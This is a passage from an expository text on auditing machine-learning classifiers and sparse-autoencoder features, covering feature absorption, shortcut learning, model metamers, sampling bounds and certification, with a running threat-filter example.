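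Each feature's figure rests on only ten texts, so chance could more easily explain the larger count than the smaller one. A feature that activates on 70% of similar texts in the long run would activate on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, but on two or fewer only about 0.2% of the time.

The new texts might also have differed from the originals in some way that mattered. To check this, annotators, including one of the authors, rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. They rated all 16 texts written for an unrelated feature as weakly related or unrelated. So most of the failures were texts that a reader would have expected to activate the feature. In the most extreme cases, eight features activated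 on none of their new texts, but for three of these the reason may be that the texts began abruptly with the words meant to trigger the feature.

Common tests of interpretability can miss low sensitivity. In one such test, from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at five short texts at a time, four of which had activated a feature, and tried to pick out the one that hadn't. They succeeded 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A feature that failed to activate on half of all threats could still score very well on this test, because the four activating texts would be threats and the fifth would usually be about something else.

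Tian and colleagues also compared autoencoders of different widths (numbers of features). Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline remained when they adjusted for how often features activate, and it appeared in all seven types of autoencoder they tested. A wider autoencoder gives the auditor more specific features, but they are less reliable detectors on average.

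These averages describe only common and fairly simple features. The study excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that stayed inactive on more than a tenth of its own examples after they were shortened. These criteria removed 51% of the features in the autoencoders with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. A feature for a rare kind of threat would probably have been removed, and its sensitivity could be better or worse than these averages.

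If 200 of the messaging service's messages last month were threats, a "threat" feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss about 100 of them. Its twelve strongest examples could still be the same as those of a feature that missed none.

### Exceptions with a pattern

Some of these failures have a known cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter, which is known for every word. One feature of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words that start with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short", although the language model could spell that word. A different feature, which responded to forms of "short", activated instead.

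Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" feature had replaced the S feature in representing the word's first letter. They trained a simple classifier to find the direction for "starts with S" in the model's activity. The "short" feature's direction aligned with it only about a fifth as much as the S feature's did, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly on the word "short", so it contributed roughly the same amount. Turning it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than turning off any other feature did. After they removed the S component from its direction, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this replacement feature absorption.

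The penalty on activity explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" is their sum. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction has to activate both at a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can represent the word by itself with an activation of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way. Because the word "short" always starts with S, the "short" direction never occurs without the other, so combining them doesn't make reconstruction worse.

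This reasoning requires one property to imply the other, and Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, it absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer features active at once. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the general feature was inactive and a single other feature had by far the largest effect.

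In the same way, a feature for threats in general could stay inactive on threats involving hammers if another feature covers those. The general feature's examples would show knives, fists and baseball bats, and few readers would notice that hammers were missing. An auditor who used this feature to search for threats would miss "I know where you park and I'll be there tonight with a hammer", even though the other feature in the language model had detected it.

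Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different effect, in which one general feature replaces several specific ones. Suppose an input involves *k* kinds of fruit. Each kind's direction is a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own, of length α and perpendicular to the others. If every active feature costs λ, representing each kind separately costs λ*k* and causes no error. Representing only "fruit" costs λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

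λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With two kinds of fruit and α² = 0.5, for example, it gives a lower loss once λ exceeds 1. In simulations, the change happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. The evidence from a small language model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. The autoencoder's preference for general words over specific ones varied between word families roughly as the theory predicts. If the theory holds more widely, an auditor looking for a feature for arson threats might find only one for threats in general, even if the network's own activity distinguishes arson threats from other threats.

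Features can also split a concept harmlessly. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. An auditor who finds both has the whole concept. Kim, Lee and colleagues looked for a worse case they call incoherent splitting, where two features divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature activated only on "state". A description of the second feature as covering references to "state" was accurate. The first feature's examples looked equally coherent, and an expert spotted the missing word only by reading the two sets side by side.

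Their system finds such pairs by comparing the features' directions and showing an expert the pairs that point in similar directions, with examples from four levels of activation. The expert labels a few dozen pairs, and a classifier extends these judgements to the rest. Three experts each worked through the 16,384 features, and their sessions found 57, 18 and 42 cases of incoherent splitting. Such splitting therefore seems rare, but the counts may well be too low. One of the authors later labelled a set of features with help from a language model, and each expert's session had found only 23% to 44% of the cases in that set. These features were harder than average, though, and the study covered only one autoencoder.

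Two 2026 papers report training autoencoders with fewer exceptions, though neither reports eliminating them. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and reports consistently less absorption in two language models. *C²R* attributes both splitting and absorption to applying the penalty to each input separately. It adds a term that encourages the autoencoder to use the same features across many inputs, and reports a significant reduction in both problems.

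Another approach is to compare two autoencoders trained on the same activity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) describes a method that matches each feature in one with its counterparts in the other, in proportion to the features' average squared activations. Suppose the first autoencoder has intact features for threats and for hammer threats, and hammer threats account for 30% of the general feature's squared activation. If the hammer feature in the second autoencoder has absorbed that part, the method assigns 70% of the general feature to its counterpart and 30% to the hammer feature, which shows the auditor where to look. These exact figures hold for an idealised case with four features, and the result is harder to interpret when thousands of features are possible matches. The auditor would also have to distinguish absorption from ordinary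 variation, because earlier work cited in the paper found that identically trained autoencoders learn different features.

### Properties that occur together

Even a complete list of the inputs that activate a feature may not show which of their properties the feature responds to. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a simple network that learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were larger and always appeared at the top right or bottom left, while the moons appeared at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules, based on shape, size and position, therefore fitted every picture, and new pictures of the same kind could not show which one the network had learned.

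| Rule | Pictures like those in training | Shapes in random positions | Shapes of random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Works | Works | Works |
| Number of white pixels | Works | Works | Fails |
| Location | Works | Fails | Works |

The network had learned to use location. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance. Anyone who had looked at the pictures it classified as stars would have seen only stars. The pictures also showed where the stars were, but people normally classify by shape and would have had no reason to notice their location.

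A shortcut is a rule like this one, which works on data similar to the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give several examples from real applications. Some networks recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

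Sometimes a shortcut is the best way to do well on the available data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have used information missing from the photograph, so a network that ignored the marks would have scored lower.

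D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with a second situation, in which an equally accurate classifier without the shortcut exists but nothing in training favours it. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on data like the training data. If these classifiers differ on other kinds of data, which one the process produces may be arbitrary.

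One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, which depends on two numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and *D*, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D* per day. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Someone who has only early case counts cannot tell these two epidemics apart, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 5% at the peak of the second. The early case counts are like a display of typical examples, because both models fit all of them but give different predictions for what comes next.

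The same thing happens with trained systems. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data by choosing differently among genetic variants that usually occur together. The predictors did about equally well on British patients like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on patients from other backgrounds. A predictor's accuracy in the first group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in the second (0.135). The researchers also trained 50 image networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. All were about 75.9% accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed under changed conditions.

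Similarly, one training run might give the messaging service a filter that detects the word "you" and a mention of a weapon, while another might produce one that detects an intention to harm. Reading more of the threats that both filters flag would not distinguish them, but testing them on near-miss pairs could.

These experiments used networks that are now old, but shortcuts remain a problem in 2026. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after evaluating 194 public models that process both images and text. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related error in models that answer questions about pictures. If an object usually appears in a certain setting in the training data, a model may report the object whenever it recognises the setting. According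 to *SPELUNKA* (2026), most methods for finding shortcuts look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a specific task. These methods are therefore of little use for a single network feature, which usually has no defined task with right and wrong answers.

### Changes that a network ignores

As described earlier, changes too small for people to see altered a prototype network's matches. A network's output can also stay the same after a change that people find enormous. For example, a filter that scores messages only by which words they contain would give the message about the hammer the same score as "a and be hammer I I'll know park there tonight where with you", which has the same words in alphabetical order. A list of last month's top-scoring messages would not reveal this, because nobody sends messages like that.

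In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for artificial networks. They showed a network an ordinary photograph and recorded the activity at one of its stages. They then started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Each later stage depends only on the one before, so the rest of the network also responded in nearly the same way. They kept an image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

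People then tried to sort the images into 16 categories. They recognised many of the metamers made for early stages, but their accuracy for the last stages was close to guessing, and many of those images looked like noise. The result was similar for ten image networks, including five trained on larger datasets, and for networks trained without labels. Two networks that recognised spoken words had metamers that sounded like noise. So a network can recognise natural images very well and also put a huge number of other images in categories where no person would put them.

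The networks differ in what they ignore. When people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. An auditor might find some of these cases by running the same inputs through a second network and looking for disagreements, although this would miss anything that both networks ignore.

Training networks on images altered to fool them reduces the mismatch. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised these networks' metamers much more easily, although metamers for late stages were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Training networks to rely less on texture and more on shape did not help. Greater resistance to deliberate attacks was not a reliable sign of more recognisable metamers either, since two networks with similar resistance differed considerably in this respect.

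How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Metamers refute the claim that a network classifies every possible image as people do, but not the claim that it does so for nearly all ordinary photographs, because random noise rarely turns up among those. They also matter if someone might deliberately send strange inputs, for example to get past a filter.

### Adding criticisms

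One remedy is to display atypical cases alongside the typical ones. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call these criticisms, meaning cases that a set of prototypes represents badly. Their prototypes are real items from a dataset. A program called MMD-critic chooses them to make the following quantity small:

MMD² = (average similarity between prototypes) − 2 × (average similarity between prototypes and data) + (average similarity within the data)

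Suppose a service has collected ten threats. Eight mention weapons and two are veiled, like "Lovely shop. Shame if it burned down". For simplicity, assume that two messages have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. With a weapon message as the only prototype, the quantity is 1 − 1.6 + 0.68 = 0.08. With a veiled threat, it is 1 − 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.28. The program chooses the weapon message because its value is lower. It then looks for criticisms in parts of the data that the prototypes underrepresent, and here it would find the veiled threats.

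This improves on a list of the clearest cases. An auditor who saw the veiled threats would know that the category includes more than weapons and could check whether the filter flags them. *SAMOSA* (2025) describes a pilot study by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo in which people classified items most accurately when they had seen both prototypes and criticisms.

But as *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) points out, MMD-critic analyses only the dataset, not the classifier. Two filters trained on the same threats would have the same prototypes and criticisms, even if one detected weapons and the other an intention to harm. The auditor has to run the criticisms through each filter to learn anything about it.

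Even then, some omissions would remain. The program selects cases that are unusual under its similarity function, so it would probably not select a hammer threat that a feature ignores, because the message closely resembles other threats. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, no criticism can show a cow on a beach. The dataset also contains no metamers unless somebody has made and added them. Any display short enough for people to read can also leave out behaviour that occurs only on very rare inputs.

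## Certification: the evidence that can support a guarantee

A filter that misses half of all threats can have the same top twelve examples as a filter that misses none. A display of examples, however well chosen, therefore supports claims only about those examples and cannot establish an upper limit on the filter's error rate.

### Examples chosen to teach

One careful way to choose examples is Bayesian teaching, which selects the ones most likely to lead a reader to the right concept. It builds on a model by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths of how a person who knows a concept should choose examples for somebody who doesn't. To teach a concept *h*, a program chooses a set of examples *D* with a probability proportional to

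*P*(learner infers *h* | *D*)

The program calculates this with a simulated learner. Suppose the program has to teach the number device's threshold of 53, and the learner starts with the same probability for every threshold. The examples "52 no" and "53 yes" give 53 a probability of 1, while "40 no" and "60 yes" give it a probability of only 1/20. The program is therefore 20 times as likely to choose the first pair.

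The method depends on people learning roughly as the simulated learner does. Vong, Sojitra and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian teaching of image categories* (2018), using a classifier that sorted photographs of children's faces by emotion. They showed 105 people a new face and three examples from each of two categories, and asked which category the classifier would choose. People predicted its choice 72.5% of the time with the best sets of examples, 69.3% with random sets and 66.6% with the worst.

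Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, asked people to predict the answers of a standard image network, ResNet-50, on test pictures chosen so that it had misclassified two thirds of them. People who saw no explanation were right 49.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. People who saw well-chosen examples and saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected the network's decision, were right 55.0% of the time. They predicted 44.0% of the network's mistakes, compared with 32.5% for the first group, but were slightly worse at predicting its correct answers.

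The improvement on the network's mistakes came from the maps. Well-chosen examples worked better than random ones only for pictures that the network had classified correctly. People tended to assume that the network would see what they saw, and examples did little to correct this assumption when the network was wrong. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto propose that people interpret an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. An auditor who reads twelve threats with a human concept of threats in mind may do the same.

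### Random samples

A random sample can support a limit on the error rate because the auditor selects it without looking at the filter's labels. Suppose the auditor draws *n* messages independently from the service's traffic and asks a reference judge, such as a panel of reviewers, to label them. Let *p* be the share of all traffic on which the filter and the judge disagree.

The chance that one random message shows no disagreement is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* show none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Because 1 − *p* is never more than *e*<sup>−*p*</sup>, this chance is at most *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>. If *p* were ln(1/δ)/*n* or more, a clean sample would have a probability of at most δ. After a clean sample, the auditor can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

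*p* < ln(1/δ) / *n*

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.

| Random messages with no disagreement | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million |

The formula requires no knowledge of how the filter works, but the labeling time rises quickly. At one minute per message, a reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to label three million messages.

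The confidence level describes the method. If a filter's disagreement rate is 1% or more, a sample of 300 will contain no disagreements at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a filter whose sample contains no disagreements has a 95% probability of having a disagreement rate below 1%.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) states the same bound and adds that the hypothesis must be fixed before the tests. If engineers correct the filter using the sample, they need a new sample to test it. They also cannot keep drawing samples until one is clean, because with a disagreement rate of 1%, they would have about an even chance of getting a clean sample within 14 attempts.

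If 200 in every 100,000 messages are threats, a random sample of 300 messages contains no threat 55% of the time, so even a filter that never flags anything would often pass a test on such a sample. To show that the filter misses fewer than 1% of threats, the auditor needs 300 randomly drawn threats and would have to read about 150,000 messages to find them.

Some narrower claims require less evidence. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies audits of statistical parity, the difference between the rates at which a system gives a positive label to two groups. An auditor can check whether the filter flags one group of users more often than another using only the filter's labels, without human judgements of the messages. By a standard bound, about 18,400 random messages from a group are enough to estimate its rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.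 The result does not identify the filter's concept, because two very different filters could have the same rates.

Ajarra and Basu also consider what happens when a company replaces its model after an audit. An approach from 2022 required the new model to agree with the old one on a teaching set, which in effect prevented any real change. Ajarra and Basu instead propose looking for new models with the same value of the audited property. They prove this is possible for any finite class of new models, given enough random samples. The messaging service could then update its filter without losing a guarantee about parity, but a guarantee about threats would need a new audit.

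### When the inputs change

The sampling bound applies only to messages from the same source as the sample. Suppose the filter wrongly flags every message about kitchen knives, and these make up 0.5% of last month's traffic. A sample of 300 would contain none of them 22% of the time. If the service then takes over a cooking forum where 30% of messages are about kitchen knives, the same filter will be wrong on at least 30% of the forum's messages, so the 1% limit no longer holds.

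No practical test lets the auditor detect all such changes. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives the example of checking whether all combinations of *n* yes-or-no properties are equally common. This takes on the order of 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> samples, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for 100 properties.

They show that the task becomes feasible if the auditor chooses a limited family of yes-or-no questions in advance, such as "Does the message mention a knife?", and checks only whether the share of "yes" answers has changed. For a family with VC dimension *d*, on the order of *d*/ε<sup>2</sup> samples are enough to detect any change larger than ε. If the answer to one of the questions is "yes" for exactly the messages on which the filter and the judge disagree, a passed test means that the disagreement rate has risen by at most ε. But the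 auditor usually doesn't know which messages those are, so can't be sure that the family includes such a question.

Bun and colleagues connect this problem to testable learning, in which an algorithm either returns a classifier with the promised accuracy or stops because the inputs don't fit its assumptions. A filter that could stop this way would be safer than one that labelled the cooking forum's messages as it would any others.

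### When the reference judge is wrong

A clean sample shows that the filter agrees with the reviewers, who can be wrong. When the filter mislabels a message, either it disagrees with the reviewers or they are wrong too. So if the filter disagrees with the reviewers on fewer than 1% of messages and they are wrong on 2%, the filter mislabels fewer than 3%.

The harm from reviewers' mistakes depends on whether the filter shares them. If the filter were perfect and the reviewers were wrong on 2% of messages, a sample of 300 would contain about six disagreements, and the auditor would underrate the filter. If the filter had learned from the same reviewers and copied their mistakes, the sample could contain no disagreements despite the filter's errors. The auditor also has to report borderline messages separately or state whose judgement the claim uses.

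Experts can be unreliable judges even when they see explanations. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, showed seven radiology residents and a medical student the diagnoses of a network that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. For each X-ray, the participants decided whether they would certify the network for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right, but also in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In 16 of those 25, one reason they gave was that they agreed with the diagnosis, so they had apparently made the same mistake. Adding examples chosen by Bayesian teaching made no reliable difference.

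The figures show that an expert's approval can't replace a reliable diagnosis, such as one confirmed by another test. The study was small and half of its cases were errors by design, so it can't be used to estimate how often doctors would approve a bad network in practice.

### Tests that separate rival hypotheses

When two properties always occur together in ordinary traffic, random messages can't show which one the classifier responds to. The auditor has to create messages that have one property without the other, as in a near-miss pair.

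Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure with a stopping rule. They call it Interventional Separation Selection:

1. Keep every candidate rule that fits the observations so far.
2. Find a permitted edit to an input for which two of these candidates predict different outputs, make the edit and run the real system.
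3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
4. Repeat until no permitted edit separates any of the remaining candidates.

Suppose the auditor has three candidates for the message filter's rule. The filter may flag messages that mention the reader together with a weapon or an injury, hostile messages, or messages that express an intention to harm.

| Test message | Reader plus weapon or injury | Hostility | Intention to harm |
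|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll bring my hammer tonight and fix your shelf" | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| "I hope somebody breaks your legs" | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| "I'll have somebody break your legs" | Flag | Flag | Flag |

If the filter passes the first two messages, only the third rule remains. The auditor doesn't need to test the third message, because all three rules predict the same label for it.

If the true rule is among the candidates at the start, the auditor never discards it, because it always predicts the system's output correctly. When the procedure stops, all the remaining candidates agree on every permitted edit, including untried ones. Since the true rule is still among them, every remaining candidate is guaranteed to match the system on those edits. The auditor can check that the candidates agree without knowing which one is true.

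### The coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects the left one of the other two if it is below 5, and the right one otherwise. The correct label depends on whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the images available for observation, digits from 5 up were reddish and lower ones greenish, so a network could get every label right by using colour instead of shape.

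Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or replacing it with one from the other size group. The networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits, about as often as labels based purely on colour do, because the networks had learned to classify by colour.

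More images of the same kind would not have helped, because the shape rule and the colour rule agree on all of them. The two rules differ on about 26% of the edits, and an auditor's prediction for each of those edits can match only one rule. Any set of predictions based on such images alone must therefore be wrong on at least 13% of the edits for one of the two rules. When one digit in ten had a random colour, which broke the pattern, training on 60,000 images reduced the disagreement to 3%.

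To test the certificates, Khanzadeh and colleagues built separate networks in which a single number represents each digit, so they could describe the candidate rules exactly. For each image, they allowed colour changes totalling at most half the range from green to red, which permitted about 212 edits. The procedure needed 13.6 of these on average. The certificate then guaranteed the network's output probability to within 0.05 for every permitted edit. The researchers checked this by running all the edits, and found no false certificates in the 1,728 runs where the true rule was among the candidates.

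Each of these certificates covers one image and a limited range of edits, which does not include replacing a digit. A wider range that included replacements contained about 757 edits per image, and the procedure needed 37.6.

Roy and Huang used a similar method to identify rules about sequences of events, such as "every pickup is followed by a delivery". A simulated teacher labelled sequences on which the remaining candidates disagreed. When the program compared all the candidates, up to 5.1 million formulas, it found a rule equivalent to the right one every time. For unrestricted sequences, it needed ten initial examples and an average of about six further questions.

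They also tried a shortcut that compared only a few candidates at a time and sometimes stopped at a wrong rule. When any sequence was allowed, random testing exposed all 44 wrong rules within 60 tests. In simulated environments that allowed only certain sequences, 300 random tests exposed only 21 of 135. The undetected rules differed from the right one on at most an estimated 0.2% of random sequences. This is consistent with the sampling bound, since 300 tests that find no disagreement only limit the disagreement rate to 1%. But an auditor who wanted to know the exact rule would have been misled.

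### When the true rule is not among the candidates

The guarantee fails if the auditor's list leaves out the true rule, and the procedure may not reveal the omission. All three candidates in the table above flag "I'll have somebody break your legs". If the real filter passes it, the auditor won't find out, because the procedure tests only messages on which the candidates disagree.

Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks to show this. Each had a unit that appeared to represent the first digit, but the network computed its output by a separate route that bypassed the unit. In every candidate, the output depended on the unit. When the permitted edits included setting the unit directly, 97% of the certificates for the wider range were false.

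The remedy is to add random edits and compare the results with the certificate's predictions. Twenty random edits exposed 69% of the false certificates. If a certificate is wrong on a share ρ of permitted edits, ln(1/β)/ρ random edits will expose it with probability at least 1 − β. For ρ = 5% and β = 5%, that is 60 edits. This is the sampling bound again, so if the auditor can justify the list of candidates only by random checks, the guarantee is statistical, even though the procedure itself is exact.

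Leaving out the true rule also harmed Roy and Huang's method. When they gave the program false hints that removed candidates from the search, it found the right rule in only 54% to 74% of runs.

Ordinary neural networks are also difficult to audit because nobody knows how to list every rule they might follow. The digit networks were unusual in having one unit per digit. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that it can be computationally very hard to determine whether a sufficiently small edit separates two candidates.

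### When the exemplars are the mechanism

An auditor doesn't need a list of guesses for a system that classifies by stored exemplars, because the exemplars, the similarity function and the decision rule together determine every label. The auditor must have all three, along with whatever converts a message into the properties that the filter compares, and must know that the service uses these parts.

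Some of the resulting guarantees cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a nearest-neighbour filter uses an ordinary distance, and a message is at distance *a* from the nearest threat exemplar and a larger distance *b* from the nearest harmless one. Moving the message by *r* changes each distance by at most *r*. The filter therefore also labels as a threat every message less than (*b* − *a*)/2 from the first one.

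In the small filter with a weight of 0.8 on tone, "I know when you finish work" is at distance 0.6 from the stored threat and 2.4 from the stored harmless message. The filter is therefore certain to flag every message less than 0.9 away from it, including "Running late", which is 0.8 away and harmless. The guarantee is correct about the filter's label, but the auditor still needs a human judgement to see that the label is wrong.

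Being able to calculate any label also doesn't mean knowing them all, because no computer could check every possible message of 200 characters. A person may understand a filter with twelve exemplars and two properties by drawing a map, but not one with a million exemplars and 128 properties. A similar limit applies to an ordinary neural network, whose weights and program also determine every label.

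### An audit of the message filter

Suppose the service's filter is an ordinary neural network, and the auditor wants to know whether it flags all text that a stranger would read as a threat. The auditor first records which version of the filter is in use and which month's messages the claim will cover. Last month there were 100,000 messages, and the filter flagged 250.

The auditor reads the twelve highest-scoring messages and agrees that they are all threats. This takes a few minutes and supports a claim about only those twelve messages. The messages also suggest some rules that the filter might follow.

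Next, a panel of reviewers reads all 250 flagged messages and finds 180 threats and 70 harmless messages. The auditor can then state that, in the panel's judgement, 28% of last month's flags were false alarms. This figure has no sampling error because the panel read every flagged message.

To look for missed threats, the auditor draws 3,000 of the 99,750 unflagged messages at random. The reviewers find no threats among them. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged messages, or fewer than 100, are threats. The filter therefore caught 180 out of at most 279 threats, or at least 64%. It may have caught nearly all of them, but showing that it caught at least 95% would take a sample of about 30,000 in which the reviewers find no threats. If the reviewers overlook the same veiled threats as the filter, even that sample would provide no evidence about those threats.

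The auditor then tests the three candidate rules. The filter lets through the messages about the shelf and about hoping that somebody breaks the reader's legs, so only "intention to harm" remains. The auditor can now conclude that if the filter follows one of the three rules, it follows this one.

To check that condition, the auditor makes 60 random edits to last month's messages, using a fixed list of word replacements and misspellings. The filter passes a threat in which "hammer" has become "h4mmer", so none of the three rules is right. The auditor changes the remaining rule to "intention to harm, in ordinary spelling" and tests it on 60 new random edits, because the first 60 were used to revise it. Every prediction is correct. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the new rule predicts the filter's label for more than 95% of edits made in this way.

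If the auditor can look inside the network and finds a feature that seems to represent threats, a sensitivity test would show how reliably the feature activates on similar messages. The auditor would need further experiments to find out how much the filter's labels depend on that feature.

The misspelling shows that the filter does not always match the intended concept. These steps still give the service a figure for false alarms, a limit on missed threats and a known weakness to repair.

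Each month, a program can check whether the share of messages that mention weapons, use another language or contain unusual spellings has changed. A large change is a reason to repeat the audit early. Even without one, last month's limit on missed threats doesn't cover the new messages, so the reviewers need a new random sample to set a limit for them. If the engineers retrain the filter to recognise "h4mmer", the auditor has to test the new version from the beginning.
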